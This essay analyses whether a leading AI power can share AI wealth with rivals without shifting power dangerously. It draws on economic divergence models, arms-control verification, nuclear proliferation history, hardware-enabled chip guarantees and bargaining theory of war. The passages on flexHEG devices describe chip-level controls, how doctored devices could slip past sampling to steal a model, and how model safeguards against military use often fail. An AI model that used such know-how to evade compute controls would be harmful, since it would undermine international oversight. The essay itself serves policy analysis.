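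Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious obstacle, because others can copy discoveries that the leader has to make itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Other countries can also train their models on the outputs of a leader's model, or buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

The leader's own companies would help its rivals catch up. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, machines and workers, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German factories, and their systems would show German workers how to build better robots. The first self-replicating robots might then be in Germany and multiply there.

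Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would do this. The government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, and a democracy might object to making other democracies poorer. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls against authoritarian countries.

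On this account, a leader that shares its technology widely gives up much of its chance to dominate through growth. Davidson also leaves out military responses. A nuclear-armed rival that expected its share of world output to fall to 2 percent might respond militarily before that happened.

### When does a lead feed on itself?

Davidson treats the spread of technology as the main uncertainty. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) builds a model for the research organisation RAND that weighs this spread against the forces that widen a lead. In this model, a "decisive economic advantage" begins when the lead widens itself faster than the follower can catch up, rather than when it reaches a particular size.

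The model tracks three gaps between two economies: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. In versions where investment adjusts slowly, it also tracks a gap in other capital. Together, these gaps determine the difference in income.

They also affect one another. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the AI. Extra income pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use. The follower counteracts these effects by copying technology, adopting AI and building its own data centers.

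An advantage can feed on itself even if AI does not directly improve AI. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if

**effect of use on quality × effect of quality on use > rate of catching up in quality × rate of catching up in use.**

Suppose the follower would close each gap at a rate of 20 percent a year if the gaps did not affect each other, so the right side is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If each effect on the left has a strength of 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If each has a strength of 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows.

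A hardware shortage does not necessarily protect the follower. It slows the leader at first, but the leader can use its higher income to buy hardware faster than the follower can. If the leader's income were a hundred times the follower's and it spent a tenth of that on AI hardware, one year's spending would equal ten years of the follower's entire economic output.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions, including head starts of 3 to 24 months. The gap closed in some runs and widened in the rest. The table divides the runs where it widened by how far the leader got within 20 years.

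| Outcome | Number of runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gap tends to close | 844 | 21% |
| Gap tends to widen but stays below 100 to 1 | 1,132 | 28% |
| Leader becomes 100 times as rich | 2,024 | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, so a self-reinforcing lead can still grow slowly. A longer head start barely changed how often the gap closed, but it made extreme outcomes more common. When investment moved quickly, the leader became 100 times as rich in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a two-year head start.

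These shares depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme runs. But Sytsma drew the strength of self-improvement from a range that was five-eighths positive, so about 2,500 runs would have included it. Nearly four-fifths of those ended with a hundredfold gap, compared with roughly one in 18 of the rest. The model therefore supports a conditional claim much better than a forecast. If better AI steadily widens its own lead, extreme inequality usually follows. Otherwise it is possible but uncommon.

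### Acting before the gap is large

Sytsma also tests what a follower could do once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's computing power and supply chains and slows its progress. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. The table covers runs that would have been extreme without a response, and gives the percentage in which each response kept the gap below 100 to 1 for the full 20 years.

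| Follower's response | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Acting earlier works better because a compounding lead has less time to grow at its full rate. Suppose one country is now 1.5 times as rich as another and the ratio grows by 30 percent a year. If a measure halves this growth to 15 percent once the ratio reaches 2, the ratio will be 28 in 20 years' time, compared with 82 if the measure starts only when the ratio reaches 20.

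In the simulations with self-improving AI, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if it began early, and far fewer if it began late. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than intensity, but this holds less well for the runs without self-improving AI, where strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

A follower also needs to control something the leader depends on, so that it can withhold it. China's hold on certain minerals might let it slow a leader's hardware production, but most countries have no comparable leverage. Acting early could also look like an attack on a leader that had only grown.

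The model leaves out much that could change these results. It assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that developers keep it under control, and it includes no alliances and no ordinary trade between the two economies. It also assumes that catching up gets no easier as the gap widens, although a follower with more to copy might copy faster. Sytsma notes that allowing for this could turn endless divergence into a very large but stable gap. He also stresses that he is not claiming such an economic advantage amounts to coercive dominance, because turning it into political or military power would depend on institutions, deterrence and choice.

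### What sharing does to the gap

In both accounts, the effect of a share depends on whether it adds to the recipient's growth. For the two countries that start with outputs of 60 and 40, a payment of 3 a year from the leader to the follower is 5 percent of the leader's initial output. The example assumes that the leader consumes less to fund the payment and the follower consumes all of it, so neither country's growth changes. The table compares a payment that stays at 3 with one that stays at 5 percent of the leader's output.

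| | At signing | After the leader grows tenfold | After the leader grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's output | 60 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Follower's output | 40 | 100 | 118 |
| Fixed payment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Payment of 5 percent | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| Follower's income that comes from the 5 percent payment | 7% | 23% | 72% |

The fixed payment soon becomes trivial. The percentage payment does much more for people in the follower country because it keeps the leader's income from ever exceeding 19 times the follower's. But it doesn't narrow the gap in output, and the follower comes to depend on the leader for most of its income. By then the leader could threaten to cut the follower's income by almost three-quarters, and carrying out the threat would save the leader money. A generous share of income can therefore both reduce poverty and increase the leader's coercive power.

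Giving the follower a share of productive capacity, such as data centers and automated factories on its territory, changes how the leader and follower grow. If the leader transferred 10 of its 60 at the start, the two would be equal and would stay equal under Davidson's formula. If it transferred 5, it would be about 3.2 times the follower's size after growing tenfold, instead of six times with no transfer. The follower would also produce most of its own income, so a threat to withhold support would be weaker.

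Productive capacity is easier to turn to military use than consumption goods are, as the conversion of car factories in the Second World War showed. Sharing it therefore gives the recipient a better base for an army as well as more independence. A leader that shares only income keeps more control over the military balance, but the recipient accepts economic decline and growing dependence.

A recipient can turn cash into capacity by investing it, but export controls limit what a rival can buy. The leader's export policy therefore helps determine whether a payment gives the recipient capacity or only money to spend.

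Model access is harder to classify. It lets the recipient use more AI, which should narrow the gap in use that Sytsma tracks. But if the provider learns from how foreign customers use its model, access could also widen the gap in quality. A recipient that runs the model on its own hardware and keeps its own data would avoid some of that widening.

### Companies and factions inside a state

A company could also try to use AI wealth to gain power over the state it operates in. In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a company could outgrow the whole world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might protect by buying most of the world's computing power, lobbying, fighting antitrust cases, or making the government too reliant on its services to shut it down.

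The company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth, far more than any company could buy. If the company began with $1 trillion of machines that could copy themselves once a month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. At one doubling a year, this would take nine years, probably longer than its monopoly would last. Davidson thinks the outcome is plausible but unlikely, though he later raised his estimate because AI might improve a great deal before the race for physical capital began.

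A company's managers can refuse sales that would help competitors, which gives the company one advantage over a country. But it operates under a government with courts, police and an army, and that government would have strong security reasons to step in once the company's industry could support an arsenal.

A faction that had already seized the government would not face that obstacle. Davidson suggests that a small group could use obedient AI systems to run the state and much of the economy, and could then block the sales that spread technology. The group would need fewer officials and workers to cooperate, so threats to resign or strike would restrain it less.

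The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a recent case of a government using its power over an AI company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

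In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled against the government, finding that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) and notes that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic had told the court that it could not monitor or switch off Claude after deployment. If that was true, the company had little power to coerce the Pentagon, but it still faced a penalty for trying to set terms.

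The government could replace the company in this case, since OpenAI and Google also make leading models. A company with the only advanced model would have more leverage, especially if hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces already ran on it. The Pentagon's response suggests that a government might act well before a company reached that position, but acting would be harder once the government's own agencies depended on the company.

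## Can a share be restricted to civilian use?

A leading state can use its power to cut off a share to coerce the recipient, but that power is also its most obvious way to keep the share civilian. If a rival buys missiles with its AI income, the leader can stop paying. But by the time the leader finds out about the missiles, the rival has already spent the money. A more cautious leader would choose a share that is hard to convert to military use, or set rules about what the recipient may build.

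### Payments, goods and narrow models

One option is to pay the rival's citizens instead of its government. Suppose the leader pays $100 billion a year and the rival's government spends a tenth of any new revenue on arms. If the money goes to the government, $10 billion goes to arms. If it goes to households that pay 30 percent of it in tax, $3 billion goes to arms. But the government can respond by cutting pensions and benefits. If it cuts them by $40 billion, it has $70 billion more to spend and puts $7 billion into arms, while households are only $30 billion better off. The rival's government would also have to allow a foreign state to send money to its people, and it might refuse if it fears foreign influence.

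A gift of finished goods frees money for other uses only to the extent that the recipient was already spending on the same need. The safest gift is therefore something the recipient could not have bought. For example, a cure for a disease that doctors could previously only manage would free only the money spent on managing it. AI may produce many such goods, which makes giving goods a better option for sharing AI wealth than it has been for ordinary aid.

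A leader could also share narrow models, each built for one civilian job. Evaluators can test a narrow model more thoroughly than a general one, and technology that helps only civilian production can give a poorer rival a reason to arm less. But few jobs are purely civilian, and even software for scheduling deliveries or designing medicines has military uses.

Even when the leader monitors access to a general model, it often can't tell what a request is for. It can partly compensate by limiting how many copies of the model run at once. This limits how many programmers and analysts the model can replace, and so how many the defence ministry can hire away from banks and hospitals. The cap works even if the monitors misread every request, but it reduces the share's civilian value in the same proportion.

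### Forfeits and arms limits

Money in escrow gives the recipient something to lose. The leader deposits several years of payments with a third party, which releases them on schedule unless the recipient breaks the agreement. If a recipient that breaks the agreement keeps whatever it gained by doing so, the fund deters it only when

**money in the fund × chance of detection > value of the breach.**

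If a breach is worth $30 billion to the recipient and inspectors have an even chance of detecting it, the fund must hold more than $60 billion. If they have one chance in ten, it must hold more than $300 billion. No fund would be large enough if the breach could bring a decisive advantage.

The third party also has to be beyond either side's control, which rules out most banks that depend on the American financial system. Forfeited money should not go back to the leader, because the leader would then profit from a false accusation.

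Another approach is to limit the recipient's arms instead of restricting the share. Fungibility then matters much less, because a cap on warships applies whatever money paid for them. The great naval powers agreed on such caps in the Washington and London treaties of 1922 and 1930. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that the treaties had no inspections, so each government relied on its own intelligence services. That was enough because warships had heavy armour and large guns, and shipyards built them differently from merchant ships. Few of the weapons that AI improves most are this easy to recognise.

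### Why some technologies resist inspection

Vaynman and Volpe trace the difference to how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. How easy the uses are to tell apart depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other.

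When civilian and military uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to verify an agreement, which can expose unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used. An inspector who visits a drone factory to rule out armed drones might also learn the weak points of surveillance drones and the trade secrets of commercial ones.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed over time, so the table covers 29 cases.

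| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States reached some agreements, using close inspection or narrow bans. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

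Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group the "dead zone". Its one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Missiles became easier to limit as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a freeze, but Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both missile and space sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

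By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

These histories are persuasive because the rivals stayed the same while the technology changed, but they don't isolate the effect of technology. The superpowers had also reached rough parity in missiles by the 1970s, and their relations worsened sharply during the anti-satellite talks. Five cases are too few to prove that nothing in the dead zone can be controlled.

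Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and they conclude that efforts to limit military AI face "insurmountable" challenges. The difference between military and civilian AI systems may be visible only in their software, so inspectors would need to see how the systems work inside. But armies and companies are likely to use AI for so many purposes that this access could expose secrets about all those uses.

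That goes somewhat further than their data. The 24 technologies are all weapons or the vehicles that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities. They say that including the excluded technologies would have made their case look stronger, because most are in the dead zone and no agreements limit them. They also admit that states had little reason to limit those technologies. A leader that pays for restraint would give states a reason, but it would still have to verify that they were complying.

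They suggest that states might do better to restrict how others use AI than what AI those others have. For example, a deal could end payments if the recipient attacked a neighbour's power grid, since an attack is easier to observe than the software behind it. But the leader could respond only after the damage was done.

A leader could instead limit the recipient's missiles, warships and aircraft, which are outside the dead zone. The recipient might then put its money into drones and cyber weapons, which are inside the zone. The limits would still be worth having if missiles, warships and aircraft were the main threat to the leader or the recipient's neighbours.

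### Atoms for Peace

The longest trial of restricting a shared technology to civilian use began in 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to spread the benefits of nuclear energy. In 1946, an American government report had warned that nuclear power and nuclear weapons relied on much the same industry. The plants that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and reactors produce plutonium as they run.

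Suppliers tried to manage this with safeguards, meaning inspections and records that track nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty also guaranteed their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept close inspection because nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from other military assets. An inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

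Safeguards did not stop some recipients from using civilian help for weapons. Fuhrmann describes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* how the United States gave Iran a research reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and "hot cells", which can be used to produce plutonium. The aid lasted from 1957 to 1979, while the two countries were allies. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran secretly experimented with extracting plutonium from material it had irradiated in the American reactor. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied.

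In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether such cases were typical, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

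Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues published replies to the article the following year in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Kroenig's own research points to a narrower danger from help with uranium enrichment, plutonium extraction or bomb designs. If most of the risk lies there, a supplier could share a good deal safely by withholding a short list of items.

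The most direct counter-evidence is Miller's (2017) *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Miller studied power reactors rather than agreements, comparing how often countries with and without reactors started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000.

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
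| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

The second definition seems to support Fuhrmann, but the 0.51 percent comes from only about four weapons programmes. One was Iran's, which began while work on its power reactor was suspended. After Miller allowed for income and industrial capacity, countries with energy programmes had 40 percent higher odds of seeking weapons, a difference that chance could easily explain. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

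Energy programmes also made little difference to whether a weapons programme succeeded. Four of the nine countries that sought weapons with an energy programme got them, compared with three of the eight that sought them without one. But counting North Korea as having had an energy programme changes the figures to five of ten and two of seven. With so few cases, Miller can show that the danger is probably not enormous but cannot rule it out.

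Both sets of findings could be right because they measure different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. These agreements may have spread knowledge without creating a large, visible industry for others to watch. Pursuing weapons can also lead a country to start an energy programme. In five of the ten countries that had an energy programme while they sought weapons, including France and South Korea, the weapons programme came first.

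Miller argues that a nuclear energy programme restrains a government as well as helping it, because it brings in foreign suppliers and inspectors who may notice a weapons programme. Miller's policy brief reports that American intelligence detected weapons efforts sooner in countries with energy programmes, and that the United States was more likely to sanction those countries. Sanctions also hurt them more. Thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programmes when Miller wrote, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Most of the others would lose electricity if their suppliers cut them off.

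Governments that wanted to hide a weapons programme often did not pursue nuclear power. Israel secretly built a reactor with French help, and Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. A recipient of shared AI could similarly hide military work by accepting monitored AI for its hospitals while its army ran open-weight models on chips that no inspector had seen.

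Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes adapting the nuclear bargain to AI. States could import the most advanced chips only if they accepted inspected safeguards, and an international agency would share AI's benefits and monitor compliance. Chip suppliers would probably find it easier to act together than nuclear suppliers did, since each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if developers no longer needed huge amounts of computing power to build the best models.

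Even if they do, the comparison between chips and reactors has a weak point. A reactor's supplier keeps its leverage for as long as the reactor runs, because the reactor stops without new fuel, whereas a chip needs nothing from its maker after delivery.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes devices, called flexHEGs, that could make an AI chip depend on regular updates. A tamper-proof case would enclose the AI chip and a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processor could stop the AI chip from working unless the owner installed a signed software update, for example every three months. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip.

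The processor could check several things:

- roughly where the chip is, from how quickly it exchanges signals with trusted servers
- how much computation went into training a model
- how a model scored on a test of dangerous abilities
- whether a model is running with the agreed safeguards

The devices could combine their records and report only a conclusion, such as that nobody used them to train a model above an agreed size. A rival could verify this without seeing the model or the data. This addresses the cause of the dead zone, which is that inspectors have to see secrets to detect a breach.

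A leader could use the same devices to share a model irrevocably. It would encrypt the model so that only particular chips in the recipient's data centers could decrypt it. The recipient could then run the model without the leader seeing its requests, but could not copy the model, retrain it or strip out its safeguards.

Permanent access seems to conflict with software that expires, because whoever signs the updates could disable the model by refusing to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers two ways to avoid this. The chips could always allow approved work, such as running a model the parties agreed is safe. Or a licence from any one of several states could be enough to keep the chips running. If the recipient were one of those states, the leader alone could not shut them down.

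The devices would be better at limiting how a recipient modifies a model than how it uses the results. According to the same work, a chip could not easily detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Private access makes this problem worse because no one outside the recipient's country would see the requests. The model itself would have to refuse military work, and safeguards like those on GLM-5.3 often fail. The leader could not fix such a weakness if it had agreed never to change the shared model.

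FlexHEGs could also support what the work calls "balance of power guarantees", promises that AI will not put one state too far ahead of the others. States could cap the size of the models they train or their total computing power. They could require whoever builds the best model to share it, perhaps at a market price. They could give each other a veto over large new training runs, or move all frontier development into a joint project. A weaker alternative, a "sovereignty guarantee", would let the leader pull ahead as long as it did not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents or otherwise threaten their security.

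States could also agree to keep their armed forces at roughly their current size. Other states could verify this even without flexHEGs, as long as AI adds to military strength only through new drones or missiles. But according to the work, AI might also add to military power without any new hardware, through better strategy, hacking or persuasion, and counting weapons would not reveal that gain. In an early example from the war in Iran, AI helped the United States strike far more targets a day with weapons it already had.

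The devices also might not withstand a determined government. The proposal includes close testing of one in every thousand finished devices. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the testers would have about a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. But a saboteur might need only one doctored device to steal a powerful model, and the testers would have a 0.1 percent chance of picking it. The proposal therefore adds other protections, including guarding factories and randomly assigning devices to buyers.

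In April 2025, only some of the device's parts existed. Nvidia's AI chips could already encrypt data and verify some of what they ran, though not for jobs spread across several chips, and Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would fix this. Amazon was working on hardware to encrypt all traffic between its servers. Tamper-proof cases that could resist a state were further from being ready.

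The American export rule of November 2026 relies on licences and on sellers checking their buyers, which suggests that flexHEGs were still not in general use. A working location lock could have disabled the restricted chips that have reached China. Even if every new chip had a flexHEG, states would still have to account for the chips already in use.

### Control or reliability

The more easily a leader can monitor and revoke a share, the less the recipient will value it and the larger the share it will demand, because it can't rely on the share continuing. Suppose a share is worth $10 billion a year. If the recipient sees a 5 percent chance after each payment that the leader will stop paying, it can expect about 20 payments, worth $200 billion in total. If it sees a 20 percent chance, it can expect only five, worth $50 billion. The leader would then have to pay $40 billion a year to make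 the second offer as attractive as the first.

That would give the recipient four times as much each year to spend on arms. A leader that can stop payments at will can limit the damage once it notices a build-up, but by then it may have paid for a faster one. A leader with good inspectors might accept this, but one that would notice a build-up only after a few years might be safer with a smaller payment that the recipient trusted.

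Dependence can also push a recipient toward the technology the leader least wants it to have. A country with ordinary power reactors can import its fuel and risk losing the supply, or enrich uranium itself, which would also enable it to make material for bombs. Similarly, a recipient that fears losing access to foreign AI has a reason to build its own chips and models. Fuhrmann suggests that nuclear suppliers should require their customers not to enrich uranium. A recipient that accepted such a rule would give up its protection against being cut off, so it would probably want a more reliable supply in return.

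A leader could reduce the problem by promising permanent access to medicines and older AI models, where control matters least, while keeping the right to withdraw newer models and computing power. Copies of the older models would add little to what the recipient could already download. But the permanent part would be worth less to a capable rival, which would still depend on the leader for whatever it wanted most.

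The leader could also promise notice before withdrawing anything. With a year's notice, a government that had moved its tax office onto a foreign model could hire and train staff to replace it. But a recipient that was secretly arming could use the model for weapons research during that year. An independent panel could waive the notice period if it found clear evidence of arming, but such evidence is harder to find with AI than with nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing plutonium, while much of what an army does with AI looks like ordinary office work.

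## Can rivals strike a bargain when the share itself shifts power?

A recipient that could lose its share at any moment has a reason to turn part of it into weapons or chips of its own, and each step it takes gives the leader a reason to stop paying. The two may still be able to make a deal, depending on how far and how suddenly each payment shifts power between them and on who sets the terms afterwards.

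### Why there is usually a deal to make

Suppose two states dispute $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon used this example in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to show that rivals nearly always have some agreement they would both prefer to fighting, because war destroys something they could have shared.

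When the odds of winning a war change, the range of splits that both states would accept shifts but does not disappear. If the first state's chance of winning rose to 70 percent, it would want at least $50 and the second at least $10, which still leaves $40 to bargain over. A state that grows stronger through AI payments can therefore demand better terms, but its new strength is not in itself a reason for war.

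Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway. They may disagree about the odds, since each has a motive to mislead the other about its strength and resolve. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. A declining state may then attack a rising one, even if it never expects the rising one to attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

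In 1939, for example, the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A share of AI wealth raises the same problem if it strengthens the recipient's position in the next negotiation.

### Small concessions and sudden jumps

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that, under fairly general conditions, a state can be willing to give a rival something that makes the rival stronger. In the model, two states share a territory. Each year the first proposes a new division, and the second either accepts it or fights a war in which the winner takes everything for good. Each side's odds of winning depend on how much territory it held the year before, so a state that gives up territory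 this year is less likely to win a war next year.

War never happens in this model if the states can divide the territory as finely as they like, a small transfer changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, and neither state prefers a gamble to a sure thing of equal average value. The first state can then always find a demand too small for the other to fight over, and it makes another one the next year.

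Suppose each state starts with half the territory, and its chance of winning a war equals its share. The second state values next year 90 percent as much as this year, and a war would do it as much harm as losing the whole territory for a year. The first state can then take one percent of the territory every year, and after 50 years the second state has nothing left. If territory had no effect on power, the first state could take 10 percent at once but nothing after that. Because territory does affect power, the second state resists large demands, but the first can keep making small ones.

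The outcome depends on how much territory affects the odds of winning. If ten extra points of territory add only five points to a state's chance of winning, the first state stops making demands once it holds 70 percent. If the second state had started with only a tenth of the territory, the first would have had to give some back. But if ten extra points of territory add 20 points to the chance of winning, the second state loses all its territory in 26 years.

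The recipient's use of an AI share determines which of these cases it resembles. If the recipient uses computing power to build better AI, and that AI helps it make better use of the next delivery, the share is closer to the 26-year case. Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect, because a small state with a secure arsenal is hard to coerce.

Peace can fail when a concession produces a jump in power. Giving up a river or a mountain pass, for example, may leave a state suddenly open to invasion. The state might agree to give up a little land if its rival could credibly promise to stop there, but a rival that had just crossed the river would have no reason to keep the promise. In Fearon's model, this leads to war only if one side already prefers fighting to the existing division, which usually means power is moderately out of balance.

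AI may produce sudden jumps in power even if the giver hands over resources at a steady rate. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the 1995 bargaining model to possible conflict between people and AI systems, and argues that steady increases in data and computing power can produce sudden gains in ability. The same would be true for two states. A tenth delivery of chips might let the recipient automate its own AI research when the first nine had not, and neither side might know in advance which delivery would do it.

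### How large a shift is too large?

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives one rule that covers these cases. Peace creates a surplus, equal to everything the two sides have to divide minus what each could secure by fighting. Bargaining fails if the amount one side could secure by fighting grows by more than that surplus from one period to the next. The declining side would need compensation for its coming losses, and the rising side cannot credibly promise enough.

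The rule also covers first strikes, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to attack first. If whoever strikes first in the $100 dispute wins 75 percent of the time, each side could expect $55 from a surprise attack, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Cyber weapons could create this pressure to strike first if they work best before the other side has patched the flaws they exploit.

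How much power can shift before war breaks out depends on how destructive the war would be and who sets the later terms. Suppose the shift is permanent, both states are very patient, and the declining state keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing, Powell's formula gives a limit of 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, as it could between nuclear powers that can both retaliate, no shift is large enough to cause war. But if the rising state sets the later terms, even a small shift can cause war, because peace then gives the declining state no more than it could get by fighting, and its chance of winning keeps falling.

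Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as being the only state with the most advanced AI. Powell argues that indivisibility is rarely what prevents a bargain. If one state would win a war over an indivisible prize 60 percent of the time, both states would do better to draw lots with the same odds, because they would avoid the damage of war. But the bargain could fail after the draw, because the loser could go to war anyway or the winner could use the prize to take everything else. If he is right, negotiators should worry less about how to split control of a powerful AI system and more about what would restrain the side that had it.

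### A two-period example

A small example shows where a deal breaks down. States A and B divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fought today, A would win with probability 0.6, and the winner would take both prizes. War costs A 0.1, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to A.

If A keeps the peace, the most B can offer it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year, if B has all the bargaining power, B will offer A only what A could get by fighting for the second prize, which is A's chance of winning by then minus 0.1. A therefore accepts peace only if

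**1 + (A's later chance of winning − 0.1) ≥ 1.1,**

which means that its later chance must be at least 0.2. The table shows what B has to pay A this year to prevent a war.

| A's later chance of winning | What A gets next year | Least A must get this year | Can B pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Only with the whole prize |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | No |

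In the last row A attacks, although this leaves both sides worse off. If war also costs B 0.1, B gets 0.7 on average, compared with 0.9 in any of the peaceful cases. B would gladly promise A an extra 0.1 next year, but by then it would have no reason to pay.

Any cost of war up to 0.2 gives the same result here, because it makes fighting less attractive by the same amount in both years. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) generalizes this model. In its version, when both states value the two years equally, the declining state fights if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles. B's chance starts at 0.4 in the example, so the limit is 0.8.

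The limit depends on who sets next year's terms. If A set them, it could demand a share equal to its later chance of winning plus the 0.1 that B would lose by fighting, and it would accept peace even if that chance fell to zero. A rival might therefore ask for a veto over the leader's next AI system as a substitute for military strength, though the veto would be useful only if the rival could enforce it.

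### Instalments

If State A is a leader whose payments strengthen its rival, it can limit the danger by paying a little at a time. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) studies a weaker state that pays a potential aggressor not to attack. It finds that a continuous stream of payments works better than a lump sum, because an aggressor that has been paid in full can make the same threat again, while one still receiving payments would lose the remaining payments by attacking.

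In one model, paying an aggressor in instalments can keep the peace even if each payment makes the aggressor stronger. This result holds for parties that are neutral about risk, but may not hold for parties that dislike it. Most governments probably dislike risk, so instalments are a weaker guarantee than they first appear.

Paying a rival in instalments also lets the leader correct mistakes. Suppose each yearly payment lowers the leader's chance of winning a war by three percentage points, and the leader would rather end the deal than lose more than 15 in total. If it learns within a year what the rival has bought, it can stop paying or buy arms of its own after losing three points, but if it takes six years to find out, it has already lost 18.

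The leader has time to react if a rival converts its share of the wealth into military or coercive power slowly and visibly. If the conversion is hidden or very fast, the leader is protected only if it can keep each payment small enough that even a complete surprise would do little harm.

Some AI shares are easy to divide into small steps. A leader can gradually add chips or rented computing power and raise the number of copies of a model that the recipient may run. Model weights are harder to divide because half of a model's weights would be useless to the recipient. The closest the leader can come to sharing weights gradually is to release older models first, each one only when freely available models have nearly caught up with it.

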